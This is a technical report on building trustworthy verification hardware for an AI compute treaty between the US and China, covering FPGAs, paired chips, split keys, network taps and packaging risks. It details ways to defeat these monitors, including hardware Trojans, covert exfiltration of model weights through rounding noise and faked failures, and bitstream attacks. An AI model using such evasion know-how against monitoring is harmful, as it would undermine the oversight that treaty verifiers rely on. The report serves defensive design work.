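Shuttles are much less suitable for the chips that go into service. A treaty that covers 100,000 accelerators would need about 100 full-size places at wafer.space, and the other services supply only 20 or 40 chips per design, which is far too few. The schedule also depends on other customers, and ChipFoundry may postpone a run that attracts too few.

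The shared masks are a worse problem, because someone could hide an altered copy of the verification chip among the other customers' designs. IHP reduces this risk in its open-source runs by requiring designers to publish their layouts, but it may also put confidential designs on the same wafers.

Other customers on a shared run could obtain the verification chip itself. For $2,000, anyone who has bought a place on a wafer.space run can also buy an uncut wafer with every customer's design on it. This is convenient for an independent laboratory that wants samples, but for chips in service it would give strangers genuine but unregistered copies, which is as dangerous as losing track of rejected wafers. The production batch should therefore have its own masks and a supervised line.

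### One design from two rival factories

SkyWater and ICsprout could both make a chip from the same code, each using its own kit. The layouts would differ, but inspectors could give both chips the same inputs and compare the outputs. Designers already move their work between factories, and Tiny Tapeout has had versions of its shared chip made in SkyWater's, IHP's and GlobalFoundries' processes. US restrictions need not prevent a trial, because the federal procurement ban names SMIC but not ICsprout. Officials could still add ICsprout to the ban.

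The Chinese kit would first need memory blocks, or the designers would have to build a small memory from ordinary cells. They would also have to run both chips at a speed the slower one could reach, and exclude circuits that behave differently in each process, such as the clock generator, from the comparison.

If the two chips ever gave different answers, at least one would be faulty or altered, and engineers could simulate the published code to find out which. Matching answers would be weaker evidence, because a Trojan might activate only on one particular 64-bit value, and trying all of them at 100 million a second would take about 5,800 years. Flashbots points out that recognising such a value takes more than 100 logic gates, so an inspector would be more likely to see the trigger than to set it off by testing.

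Becker and colleagues demonstrated two alterations that comparing outputs would not expose. One made an encryption circuit leaky, and the other weakened a random-number generator, whose numbers should differ from chip to chip anyway. Comparing outputs would also miss any flaw in the code, including one a designer added deliberately, because both chips would share it.

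## Reprogrammable chips whose logic is set after manufacture

A factory that makes a verification chip from its layout can work out which circuits are worth altering. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) has no specific function when it leaves the factory, and its owner sets one later by loading a file. If two states bought ordinary FPGAs and turned them into verification chips themselves, a factory that wanted to tamper with the chips would have to do so without knowing what they were for.

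### Tables, switches and a bitstream

Most of an FPGA is a repeating pattern of small lookup tables, storage cells and wires, with electronic switches that connect them. A table with four inputs holds 16 bits, one for each combination of inputs, and outputs the bit that matches. To make a gate that outputs 0 whenever inputs A and B are both on, or C and D are both on, the owner stores 0 for the seven combinations where that is true and 1 for the other nine. Storing different bits would turn the same table into a different gate.

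A file called the bitstream fills the tables and sets the switches. The design starts as code, as it does for a fixed chip. Software divides it into pieces that each fit one table, gives each piece a position in the array, chooses routes for the connections and writes the bitstream. Most FPGAs lose their settings when the power goes off and reload the bitstream from a separate memory chip, but some store it permanently.

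### Hiding the function from the factory

Huang's *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* argues that a back door in a few lookup tables is of little use if the owner can rearrange the design at random. To be sure of compromising the right function, a factory would have to add circuitry across much of the array. This would enlarge the silicon noticeably, which an X-ray could detect without damaging the chip. An X-ray would not detect altered dopants, because they take up no extra room.

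Keeping the buyer secret also helps. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), a guide to protecting military FPGAs, notes that an adversary who alters a whole FPGA family at the design stage cannot single out one user. The states could go further and buy chips that distributors had in stock before negotiations began.

Huang put the argument into practice in Precursor, a pocket-sized development device for secure communication. According to Hackaday's *Bunnie's Betrusted Makes First Appearance as Mobile FPGA-Based SoC Development Kit* (2020), it contains a Spartan-7 FPGA from Xilinx, a US company that AMD now owns, and a smaller one from Lattice. Owners can compile the published processor design and load it into the Spartan-7. Huang's *What is a System-on-Chip (SoC)* explains that owners can change a 64-bit number in the code, called the seed, to get a different arrangement of the design on the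 chip. Anyone who compiles the same code with the same seed gets the same bitstream.

Two rival states would both want a say in the seed used to generate the bitstream. Each could choose a secret number, publish its hash and then reveal the number, and software could combine the two numbers into the seed. Cankaya and colleagues propose this kind of coin flip for choosing random values in packet headers. Once the seed is set, both states could generate the bitstream separately and check that their copies match.

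### The odds for a fixed alteration

The Spartan-7 chip in Precursor has 32,600 lookup tables. The factory could alter one of them, at the same position on every chip, so that a secret signal makes it give the wrong output. The attack works only if that table holds one particular piece of the design, such as the gate that reports whether a training run exceeded the limit. If that piece is equally likely to be placed in any table, the chance that it is placed in the altered one is 1 in 32,600.

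A more ambitious factory could alter *t* of the *N* tables, and the design might contain *m* pieces that would each serve its purpose. The chance of at least one match is then about

1 − (1 − *t*/*N*)^*m*.

If the factory alters one table in a hundred and has 20 useful targets, the chance rises to 18 per cent.

The states also have to decide whether every chip gets the same arrangement. If 100,000 chips share one, a factory that altered a single table has a 1 in 32,600 chance of compromising them all, and otherwise compromises none. If each chip has its own arrangement, the factory can expect to compromise about three chips, and has a 95 per cent chance of compromising at least one. Three chips are far too few to hide a large training run, but one in the right place might be enough to steal a model. The factory's government could also identify the compromised chips, because it would see the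 bitstreams when it checked them. A shared arrangement is therefore safer for a Prover that fears theft, while separate arrangements rule out the small risk that every chip is compromised at once.

These odds are too favourable to the states. Layout software puts connected pieces close together and near the memories and pins they use, so a factory can guess their positions better than chance. The calculation also assumes the states choose the seed after the factory delivers the chips, and that an altered table cannot detect what it holds. Most importantly, it assumes the factory attacks only the tables, but some of the most useful targets are circuits the owner cannot move.

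### The parts the owner cannot move

The whole design passes through the configuration loader, a fixed circuit that receives the bitstream and writes it to the array. A dishonest factory could build a loader that changes certain bits or accepts a bitstream it should refuse. Xilinx's 7-series, which includes the Spartan-7, also has an internal port through which a running design can read its own settings. Precursor's design occupies this port so that no other function can use it, and an owner can confirm in the bitstream that the port is inactive. But that check works only if the chip does what the bitstream specifies.

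Memories, multipliers, clock circuits and transceivers are fixed as well. Changing the seed may change which memory block holds a piece of data, but it can't move the blocks. In a network tap, all the traffic passes through the transceivers, so someone who altered a transceiver could leak data without knowing the design in the array.

Many FPGAs also have a fixed circuit that decrypts the bitstream and checks that it comes from an approved source. A treaty would depend heavily on this check, because the Prover could otherwise load a design that signs false reports. NSA recommends checking the bitstream every time it loads and disabling the test pins before the device enters service. It warns that most FPGA families check less strictly when a design changes part of itself while running.

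The vendor's design software could insert a Trojan as it turns the code into a bitstream. The NSA considers it impractical for a single military programme to prove the software clean, and advises engineers to check that the finished bitstream is logically equivalent to the code. This check is difficult because vendors keep the bitstream format secret. Two teams could instead build the design with separately obtained copies of the software and compare the results, but they would miss a change the vendor had put in every copy.

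Open tools could reduce this dependence. Volunteers have been working out the bitstream format of Xilinx's 7-series, and Huang argues that their work already lets people notice when a bitstream activates an unfamiliar feature. But in a talk transcribed as diyhpl.us' *Bunnie Studios*, he admits that the tools are too complicated for anyone to be confident they contain no back doors.

### Flaws in two FPGA families

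In May 2012 a draft paper by two British security researchers, Skorobogatov and Woods, reported a back door in the ProASIC3, an American FPGA with military uses. Schneier (2012), in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, reproduces their main claims. They said they had extracted a key that let them read the chip's configuration, replace its owner's keys or permanently damage it, and that the same key worked on three related chip families.

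Blogs and online forums soon blamed Chinese manufacturers. Skorobogatov replies in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that the paper never accused them. The researchers thought the design company, Actel, had probably put the feature there, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research project* page.

Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip* recounts that Microsemi, which had bought Actel in 2010, at first said it could neither confirm nor deny the report. The company then said that the key was supposed to open an internal test facility, which it had disabled in all the chips it shipped. It added that nobody could enter the facility on a programmed chip without the customer's passcode, and that the highest security setting blocked access even with the passcode. The researchers answered that they could extract the passcode too, and that Microsemi had not told customers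 about a fuse they needed to set for full protection. Errata Security (2012) suspected that both sides were right, and that many customers were using a lower security level than they realised. Skorobogatov later reported that Microsemi had confirmed that the feature was the factory test interface.

Such a feature would pose the same danger to a treaty whether it was a back door or a test interface, because it would work wherever the owner placed the design. A dishonest factory might also reactivate a feature that the designers had turned off. A researcher whom Schneier quotes thought that a factory could easily do this by flipping a bit, but could hardly have added such a complex feature itself.

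In 2020, *The Unpatchable Silicon*, by Ender, Moradi and Paar, described a flaw in the circuit that protects the bitstream in Xilinx's 7-series chips and the older Virtex-6 family. The researchers broke the 7-series encryption by using a feature meant for updates and recovery from failed starts to make the chip reveal its decrypted bitstream, which they could then modify. Only replacing the chip removes the flaw, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Critical "StarBleed" Vulnerability in FPGA Chips Identified* (2020). The team had informed Xilinx and thought its latest series very unlikely to be affected.

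Under a treaty, the Prover would already know the design, so reading the bitstream would matter mainly if it contained a secret key, as Precursor's does. The greater danger is a modified bitstream that sends the Verifier false reports.

In *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, Huang describes reproducing the attack and finding easy ways round a defence that its discoverers had suggested. Precursor's resistance to tampering therefore depends largely on glue over its memory chip and test port. Huang still preferred the 7-series because researchers had studied it for years and had found no secret access modes or flaws that would allow a fully remote attack. Two states negotiating a treaty could reasonably do the same and choose an FPGA whose weaknesses they both know, provided the enclosure can protect it.

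### How the US military treats FPGAs

The Department of Defense's *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014) reported that custom chips made up less than 2 per cent of the chips the department acquired. It described FPGAs as a common, cheaper alternative that companies made offshore and sold commercially. The department therefore focused on what happened after manufacture, advising that people with security clearances should mount critical FPGAs on their boards and program them at cleared sites. DMEA, the agency that accredits trusted suppliers, also studied whether a major vendor and a US foundry could produce a family of trusted FPGAs.

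The 2023 guide goes further for systems whose failure would cause extremely grave harm. It lists ten threats and assumes that at least one person with a security clearance is working for the adversary. It therefore relies on independent teams that repeat or check each other's work. A treaty could adopt this method with one team from each state.

NSA also describes a way to detect a swapped chip. Engineers load a temporary circuit that derives an identity from random variations in the silicon, record that identity and erase the circuit. After assembly they load the circuit again and check that the identity matches. None of this proves that the original chip is free of malicious functions, and the guide says that no practical amount of evaluation can guarantee that an FPGA family has none designed into it. It asks military programmes to have a government laboratory network evaluate the families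 they use. China could not rely on those evaluations, because the network shares some of the results only with people who hold clearances.

### Suppliers in both countries

The United States and China both have several FPGA companies, and their products overlap around 28 nm.

| Company | Country | Nodes of representative families |
|---|---|---|
| AMD (formerly Xilinx) | US | 7, 16 and 28 nm |
| Altera | US | Intel 7 (a 10 nm-class process) and 28 nm |
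| Lattice | US | 16, 28 and 40 nm |
| Microchip (owner of Microsemi) | US | 28 and 130 nm |
| Pango Micro | China | 28 and 40 nm |
| Anlogic | China | 28 and 55 nm |
| Gowin | China | 22 and 55 nm |
| Fudan Microelectronics | China | 28 and 65 nm |

An FPGA may be made outside the home country of the company that sells it. TSMC in Taiwan makes FPGAs for AMD, an American company, and has also made them for Gowin, a Chinese one. Each state could buy from a company in its own country, but its rival would then have to trust that company's configuration loader, fixed circuit blocks and design software.

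### FPGA or fixed chip

Huang estimates that an FPGA costs perhaps 50 times as much as a fixed chip with the same functions and runs at a fifth to a tenth of the clock speed. According to *The Precursor*, Precursor's processor runs at 100 MHz. The main processor in Baochip-1x, Huang's later fixed chip, is more than three times as fast. FPGAs also use more power. In a 2007 comparison at 90 nm, Kuon and Rose found that logic built from tables used about 14 times as much dynamic power as the same logic built from standard cells.

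An FPGA can make up for its low clock speed by running many circuits at once. At 250 MHz, a hash circuit that completes one round per cycle handles 2 gigabits per second, so a 100-gigabit-per-second link needs 50 of them. The comparable circuit in Precursor uses about 2,800 lookup tables, so 50 copies would need about 140,000, more than four times as many as Precursor's Spartan-7 has. Larger FPGAs have enough tables, and transceivers fast enough for the link.

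This makes FPGAs a good choice for network taps, which serve a whole cluster and so need far fewer chips than a device on every accelerator. Cankaya and colleagues propose FPGA-based taps and hash processors. Their design does not require a processor that both sides trust. A small demonstration would need only one server running a model, one FPGA-based device and one verification server. They expect the parts to cost less than the engineers' time, which they estimate at a few months for a small team.

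Fixed chips are harder to tamper with because nobody can give them a new function by loading a different file, but their stored keys are still vulnerable. Huang estimates that once a well-equipped laboratory has studied a chip model, fixed or reprogrammable, it can extract the permanent keys from another copy in days for tens of thousands of dollars. Both kinds need a good enclosure, but an FPGA depends on it more.

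For a first agreement with a few thousand taps or modules, FPGAs look like the better choice. The states could buy them at once, correct mistakes with a new bitstream, and come much closer to Cankaya's target of deployment within weeks or months than they could with a new chip. The advantage shrinks as numbers grow. If a fixed chip cost $2 and an equivalent FPGA $100, the savings on about 11,000 chips would cover a $1.1 million mask set. Huang hoped that people would audit Precursor's design on the FPGA for a couple of years before anyone made it as a fixed chip. States could do the same under a treaty, although the factory that made the fixed version would again know where every function was.

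## Pairing chips from rival makers, or needing none that both trust

The United States and China could each make a verification chip in their own foundries, and a verification module could carry both chips and act only when their outputs matched. A factory that knows where every function sits on its chip could then do less harm, because that chip could not act alone. Pairing can stop a false report even if one of the two factories is dishonest, while in split manufacturing one dishonest factory is enough to spoil the chip.

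### Two chips that must agree

Aarne and Petrie suggest pairing chips for countries that cannot agree on a common design. Each bloc would design and make its own security processor to a shared specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. They think it would work best with only two blocs. A country outside both could rely on the device as long as it believed that the two were not colluding. Wahby, Howald and colleagues, in *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), warn that two commercial foundries might well collude, because so few companies run the most advanced factories. The United States and China are less likely to collude, since each wants to catch the other cheating.

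Comparing two chips in a laboratory can easily miss a Trojan that waits for one secret 64-bit value. A module that compares their outputs throughout its service is more likely to catch it, because the attacker has to send the value at some point to activate the Trojan, and the module can detect it if the altered chip then gives a different output. The comparison can also expose a flaw that one state hid in its code, provided each state writes its own code from the shared specification.

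Even two honest chips would produce different random numbers, so the pair would have to generate them jointly, using the kind of coin flip that states could use to choose an FPGA's seed. The result is unpredictable if at least one chip generates its number honestly, so this method would defeat the weakened random-number generator that Becker and colleagues described.

Some component still has to compare the two outputs, and Aarne and Petrie do not settle who would make it. They write that an enclosure trusted by both sides would have to protect this comparator, and suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. Their study leaves out the details of connecting the chips. The comparator only has to check whether two strings of bits are equal, so engineers might be able to build it from separate components large enough to inspect. They could also avoid the comparator by connecting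 the chips in series, so that either chip can block a message.

Aarne and Petrie describe an alternative for the enclosure that avoids duplication. Each bloc would make the enclosures for the other's accelerators, so it would have a strong reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this arrangement to the guarantee processor, because a flaw hidden in its licensing mechanism could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

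Duplication also costs money. Aarne and Petrie suppose that a second chip raises the security overhead from 5 to 10 per cent of the cost of the AI chip, which they do not consider fatal. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification hardware only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. The second chip would bring the overhead up to that 10 per cent limit.

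### Which chip protects whom

The Verifier's chip guards against forged reports. It takes its own measurements and signs the result with its own key, and the Verifier ignores any report without that signature. The Prover's factories never handle this chip, so they cannot rig it.

To guard against leaks, the Prover's chip sits between the Verifier's chip and the outside world. It computes what the report should contain and lets the report through only if it matches. If the Verifier's chip came last, it could add stolen data after the check. The Prover's chip can safely come last because any change it made would invalidate the Verifier's signature. It could hold a report back, but the Verifier would notice that one was missing.

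A chip's signatures could carry stolen data. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature, and a rigged chip could instead use numbers that encode pieces of a model. The states could prevent this by using a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message.

Both chips also need to receive the same raw data directly, because the Prover's chip could alter any measurements it passed to the Verifier's chip. Pairing removes the need to trust a rival's factory, but the module still needs an enclosure that keeps the Prover from extracting the Verifier's key.

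### Either side can stop the device

Suppose each chip independently has a 10 per cent chance of a fault during its service.

| Arrangement | Chance that every chip fails | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 10% | 10% |
| Two chips | 1% | 19% |
| Three chips | 0.1% | 27.1% |

With two chips that must agree, a wrong report gets through only if both fail and produce the same error. The chance of that is at most 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1). But a fault in either chip stops the device, and the chance of that is 19 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), almost twice the 10 per cent for a single chip.

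The 1 per cent figure applies to accidental failures. A Prover that intends to cheat already controls its own chip, so it needs only the Verifier's chip to fail, and the chance of that is still 10 per cent.

A rule that locks the device when its paired chips disagree would also let the United States halt a Chinese data centre by making the American chips disagree with their partners at a chosen moment. This is the remote shutdown that Provers fear. A milder rule would withhold the report but leave the accelerator running while inspectors found out which chip was at fault. The Prover might then cause faults to hide forbidden work, so the treaty would have to limit the number of missing reports.

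A limit on faults would also restrict a small leak. Cankaya points out that a malicious device can leak one bit to its maker each time it gives a wrong answer on purpose. The maker learns more if it can also see which report failed. A chip that spoils one report in a million can convey about 20 bits through which report it spoils.

Aircraft designers avoid unnecessary halts by adding a third processor. The Boeing 777's flight computer repeats each calculation on three processors and takes a majority vote (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, *A Touch of Evil*, 2017). If each processor independently has a 10 per cent chance of failing, at least two of the three fail only 2.8 per cent of the time. A treaty module could add a chip from a third country, but under majority voting that country could side with either rival to approve a false report or release a secret. Requiring all the chips to agree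 protects both states better but causes more interruptions.

### One key spread over three chips

Mavroudis and colleagues built a working system that divides a signing key among chips from different manufacturers. They put 120 commercial smart-card chips on one circuit board, in 40 groups of three, and the three chips in each group come from different makers. An FPGA carries messages between the chips, but the design does not require anyone to trust the FPGA.

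Each chip in a group chooses a secret number *x*ᵢ and calculates *Y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ*G*, where *G* is a publicly known point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying *G* by a number is easy, but working back from the result to the number is not feasible. The chips first exchange hashes of their *Y*ᵢ values and only then reveal the values themselves, so that no chip can choose its share to suit the others. The group's public key is

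*Y* = *Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + *Y*₃.

The matching secret key is *x* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃, but no chip ever calculates that sum.

To sign a message, each chip also uses a one-time secret number *r*ᵢ. The host computer adds up the three public points *r*ᵢ*G* to get *R*. Hashing *R* together with the message gives a number *e*, and each chip returns *r*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ*e*. The host adds the three answers to get *s*, and the pair (*s*, *e*) is the signature. Anyone can check the signature by calculating *sG* + *eY*, which equals *R* if the signature is genuine, and confirming that hashing this result with the message gives *e* again.

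The key stays safe unless all three chips in a group collude. If each maker independently has probability *p* of supplying a bad chip, a group of *k* chips keeps the key safe with probability 1 − *p*^*k*. With three makers and a 10 per cent risk each, that probability is 99.9 per cent.

The full board produced 77 signatures or 315 decryptions a second. A signature took about half a second, plus 0.17 seconds of preparation that the chips can do in advance. Dividing the key added less than 1 per cent to the time for signing or decrypting, because the chips work in parallel. Creating a key took about 0.09 seconds longer for each extra chip. One group can sign almost twice a second, which is ample for a verification module that reports once a minute.

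A treaty module could use one American and one Chinese chip, each holding half of the key. A maker that kept a copy of its chip's half could not forge a report with it.

The system protects the key but signs whatever an authorised host submits, true or not. In a verification module, each chip would therefore have to check the measurements before contributing to the signature. Mavroudis and colleagues also assume that an honest operator chooses the chips and that the chips' software has no back doors. Rival states have no such operator, and each would have to confirm what software both chips were running.

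One dishonest chip can stop its group from signing. Since all 40 groups contain the same mix of makers, one dishonest maker could stop the whole board. Mavroudis and colleagues consider such sabotage easier to detect and repair than a slow leak. Under a treaty, however, the replacement chip would have to come from the same rival.

### A slow trusted chip that checks a fast one

Two chips that repeat each other's work can run no faster than the slower one. Wahby and colleagues tried to avoid this by having a chip from an old, trusted factory check the work of a faster chip from a modern, untrusted factory. The untrusted chip performs a calculation and sends the trusted chip a proof that the answer is right. In most of their comparisons, the trusted chip is made at 350 nm and the untrusted chip at 7 nm.

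The method applies to calculations that consist of layers of additions and multiplications modulo a large prime. The slow chip starts from the claimed outputs and sends the fast chip queries that depend on random numbers. Each round turns a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer before it, until the slow chip can check the last claim against the inputs. For *d* layers of *G* operations each, repeating the calculation takes about *d* × *G* steps, while checking it takes a number of steps proportional to *d* × log *G*, plus the work of reading the inputs and outputs.

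A wrong answer passes with a probability of at most

(log *n* + 5*d* log *G*) / *q*,

where *n* is the number of outputs, *q* is the prime and the logarithms are to base 2. For 20 layers of 16,384 operations and a prime of 2^61 − 1, the probability is below one in a million billion. This guarantee holds whatever strategy the fast chip follows.

The arrangement is worthwhile only when the two factories are more than a decade apart in technology and the calculation involves tens of thousands of operations that fit the required form. For large number-theoretic transforms, which engineers use in signal processing and some cryptography, the pair did two to three times better than a 350 nm chip working alone. For several hundred elliptic-curve multiplications at once, it did about twice as well. Even then, it took orders of magnitude more resources than simply trusting the 7 nm chip. These results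 come from circuit-design software, simulations and a cost model, because Wahby and colleagues did not manufacture the chips.

The slow chip also needs data that a trusted party has prepared in advance. At 10,000 calculations a second, the chip would use up a 10-terabyte drive of this data in about a day. Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017) point out in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* that the earlier cost comparison ignored the work of preparing this data.

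Verification chips would rarely meet these conditions. Hashing consists largely of operations on single bits, which become very large when rewritten as additions and multiplications modulo a prime. The arithmetic of AI accelerators also fits this form poorly. Even a proof that the fast chip's answer is right does not show that the chip has kept the data secret.

Cankaya proposes a simpler way to recheck AI work. A small trusted chip would send the Prover's declared inputs, but not the declared output, to a fast, untrusted accelerator, then compare the accelerator's result with the declared output. The accelerator could not fake a match without access to that output. But if the Prover had made the accelerator, the Prover could hide the output in the inputs. The Verifier should therefore avoid accelerators that the Prover could have rigged.

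Another possibility is a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that a computation was correct without revealing the model or its data. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 accelerator to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving 3,200 sampled passes would keep one A100 busy for about 30 days, or 30 of them for about a day. The proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so they do not exactly reproduce the rounding in the original computation. Cankaya treats them as a fallback until they improve.

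### A network tap with no shared processor

Cankaya and colleagues designed their network tap so that neither state has to trust the other's processors. Traffic and hashes pass through it in five steps.

1. Before packets arrive, the two sides' devices generate a list of random numbers with a joint coin flip.
2. A processor called an active warden uses these numbers to overwrite parts of each packet's header that the sender could otherwise choose freely, such as port numbers. Those choices could carry hidden messages.
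3. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can signal through the gaps between them.
4. The Verifier's hash processor hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends the hashes out on a separate optical fibre.
5. A relay that the Prover controls receives the hashes and transmits them again on its own schedule. This removes signals that the hash processor might have hidden in the timing or the light.

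Passive optical splitters let each side check the other's equipment. A splitter sends part of the light in a fibre down a second path. The simplest kind is made of glass fibres fused together. It has no logic to corrupt, and Cankaya expects that inspectors could check it under a microscope. One splitter gives the Prover a copy of the hashes, which it compares with hashes of its own records. Another gives the Verifier a copy of what the Prover's relay sent, so it can confirm that the relay changed nothing. Both sides can also check that the warden used the agreed random numbers.

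Each state makes the comparison on its own processor, so this approach doesn't need the jointly trusted comparison component in Aarne and Petrie's proposal. It works for a tap because the tap only reports. A device that had to shut down an accelerator would still need a way to combine two results into a single action.

A copy of the hashes lets the Prover detect a leak only after the data has left. The Prover could prevent leaks by having its relay hold each hash until its own processor had calculated the same one. Cankaya wants a similar rule for the secure facility that rechecks sampled work, where even the Verifier's computers handle unencrypted data. Three sets of computers, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party, would have to produce the same result before it could leave the building.

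Even a correct hash can reveal the data it covers if it covers too little. AI services often send their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token in a predictable format, the Verifier could hash every possible token in advance and look up the answers in a table. Cankaya and colleagues recommend covering at least ten tokens with each hash.

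### Remaining leaks and missing hardware

The largest remaining leak would help a Prover send out the results of undeclared work. Rounding can make an AI model's output vary slightly when someone repeats the computation, so the Verifier has to tolerate small differences. A cheating Prover could use these differences to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In a cluster of 200,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the Prover controls every output.

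Faked hardware failures could carry much less hidden information. A cluster of that size would normally have about 96 failures a day, and the point at which each one cut off an answer could convey up to 13 bits, for a total of roughly 1,000 bits a day. The design does not limit hidden messages coming into the data centre, and it relies on physical security to stop signals sent by radio or through power cables.

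Repeating the original computation exactly would close most of the largest leak. In a working paper dated 23 June 2026, Cankaya reports reproducing the rounding of a 4-billion-parameter model in software. The program is an unoptimised proof of concept, and doing the same for large models is still an engineering problem.

When Cankaya wrote the working paper, the tap still awaited a hardware test, and nobody had built an active warden directly in an FPGA's logic. The most advanced one Cankaya knew of was a reprogrammed network switch. It was also unclear how a processor could securely report a disagreement, since the Prover controls the building and might interfere with the message.

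*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related design that also doesn't require either side to trust the other's hardware. All traffic passes through a device that belongs to the Verifier and records commitments to the encrypted data. The Verifier later picks outputs at random, and the Prover must show that a permitted computation predicts them well, because better predictions leave less room for hidden data.

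None of these designs can detect a data centre that the Verifier does not know about. In the comments on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum version of the working paper, a reader objected that the states would still need a mutually trusted way to track AI chips. Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important but left it outside the proposal.

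## Packaging, assembly and testing after the wafer leaves the fab

A foundry delivers wafers, and an assembly and test house turns them into finished chips, usually in another factory and often in another country. Even a perfect inspection of the wafers would therefore miss any tampering at this later stage. Coleman's panel, which reviewed the US military's chip supply, thought packaging and testing were much riskier than wafer manufacture.

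### From wafer to sealed chip

The plant first tests the dies while they are still part of the wafer. Fine needles touch the contact pads of each die, and a tester runs the circuit and records the result on a wafer map, a grid that shows which dies work. A saw then cuts the wafer apart. One machine glues each good die to a metal frame or a small circuit board, and another connects the die's pads to the package's contacts with thin wires. The plant moulds plastic around the die, tests the finished chip, marks it with a laser and ships it.

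| Step | What a dishonest plant could do | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe test | Read out secrets, or fail good dies in order to keep them | Wafer map and tester log, with observers present |
| Cutting | Keep some dies | Count of dies, including rejects |
| Mounting | Use a different die, or add a second one | Log linking each package to a wafer position; X-ray |
| Bonding | Wire up a hidden die or a test pad | X-ray compared with the wiring diagram |
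| Sealing | Use materials that make the chip fail early | Tests on sampled packages |
| Final test | Copy keys, or leave test access open | Readout of each chip's lock state |
| Marking | Put a genuine serial number on another chip | Comparison with the number stored inside |
| Shipping | Exchange a tray of chips | Seals, and a new identity check on arrival |

Some of these records have gaps. For example, a readout of the lock state cannot show whether someone copied the keys before the chip was locked.

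### An honest die in a dishonest package

The simplest attack is to mount a different die of the same size in place of the genuine one. Inspectors who opened only a sample of the finished chips would almost certainly miss a single substitute.

Inspectors can check the identity of every chip. If each die holds a secret key before packaging and inspectors have recorded the matching public key, they can later have the finished chip sign a random number. A substitute would fail unless someone had copied the secret key.

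The identity check does not detect tampering that leaves the genuine die in the package. A plant could place a second die between the genuine one and the outside contacts, where it would forward the inspectors' challenge and return the correct signature. During service, the added die could alter measurements before they reached the genuine die, which would then sign false data with a valid key. Fraudsters have done something similar with stolen bank cards, mounting a second chip over the real one so that the card accepted any PIN while the real chip handled the rest of the payment.

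### Where the work takes place

China had about 30 per cent of the world's assembly and test capacity in 2022, Taiwan slightly less, Malaysia about 7 per cent and the United States about 3 per cent, according to *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), a report by the consulting firm BCG and the US chip industry's trade association, SIA. These figures include plants that chipmakers run for their own products.

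Outsourced chip packaging is even more concentrated. Taiwanese and Chinese companies have more than 70 per cent of the market, according to *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026). Malaysia has about 13 per cent of outsourced capacity, according to go-international, an Austrian export programme. But many of the plants in Malaysia have foreign owners. Intel and Taiwan's ASE, the largest packaging company, have announced new plants in Penang.

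The United States has used subsidies to bring chip packaging back to the country. In July 2024 the government proposed a subsidy of up to $400 million for the American company Amkor to build a plant in Peoria, Arizona (SEMI, 2024). TrendForce's *TSMC, Amkor Sign 10-Year Arizona Advanced Packaging Pact* (2026) reports that TSMC signed a ten-year agreement to buy packaging and testing there. Nvidia agreed to pay $1.5 billion in advance, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (2026). In September 2026 Amkor raised its planned investment to about $12 billion. But production was not due to start until early 2028, according to SemiMedia's *Amkor to build $2 bln advanced chip packaging plant in Arizona* (2025).

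China started from a much stronger position. Its government has supported the chip industry as a whole with about $142 billion in equity funds, by BCG and SIA's count, and aimed for 70 per cent self-sufficiency by 2025. Evertiq's *Chinese firms gain ground in 2024 top 10 OSAT ranking* (2025) attributes the rapid growth of Chinese packaging companies to domestic demand and state support. Li's *China claims five places in 2025 global OSAT top 10* lists five of them among the world's ten largest in 2025.

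A treaty would need little of this capacity, because packaging 100,000 small chips is a minor order. Both states already have plants that can do it, including the US military's accredited suppliers. The Arizona plant matters more for AI accelerators, which need advanced packaging. For a simple verification chip, the states can choose a plant based on the access it gives their inspectors.

### How a chip gets its identity and its locks

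Designers leave a chip's test circuits accessible in the factory and provide a way to block access before the chip goes to a customer. Plants usually also assign the chip its identity during testing, since their equipment is already connected to it.

Chowdhury, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), a team at Intel, describe a flow with four stages:

1. During the probe test, each die gets a secret key and a matching public key. The die can generate them itself, or the plant can load a pair made elsewhere. The tester reads the public key and puts it in a signed record with the die's identifier.
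2. A separate certificate facility receives the record. A certificate authority then signs a certificate linking the public key to that die.
3. After packaging, the plant writes the certificate into the chip, usually by burning fuses.
4. The plant disables access to the certificate's storage, and software on the finished chip can use the certificate to prove the chip's identity.

The certificate facility never handles a secret key, so it cannot leak one. However, because it never sees the chip, a dishonest test house could submit a public key whose secret key was on an ordinary computer, and the facility would certify the public key as belonging to a genuine chip. Under a treaty, inspectors from both states should watch the probe test and sign the list of public keys themselves. They would also have to make sure nobody could copy the secret keys, which depends on how the chips create them.

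OpenTitan is a partly open root of trust, and its *Device Provisioning* assumes that neither the foundry nor the test house can keep a secret. Only the chip and one server on the factory floor, which has a protected module for keys, are trusted with secrets. But the check that a die is genuine assumes that the foundry and the test house do not collude. Two companies under the same government might well collude, which is a reason to put wafer manufacture and testing in different countries.

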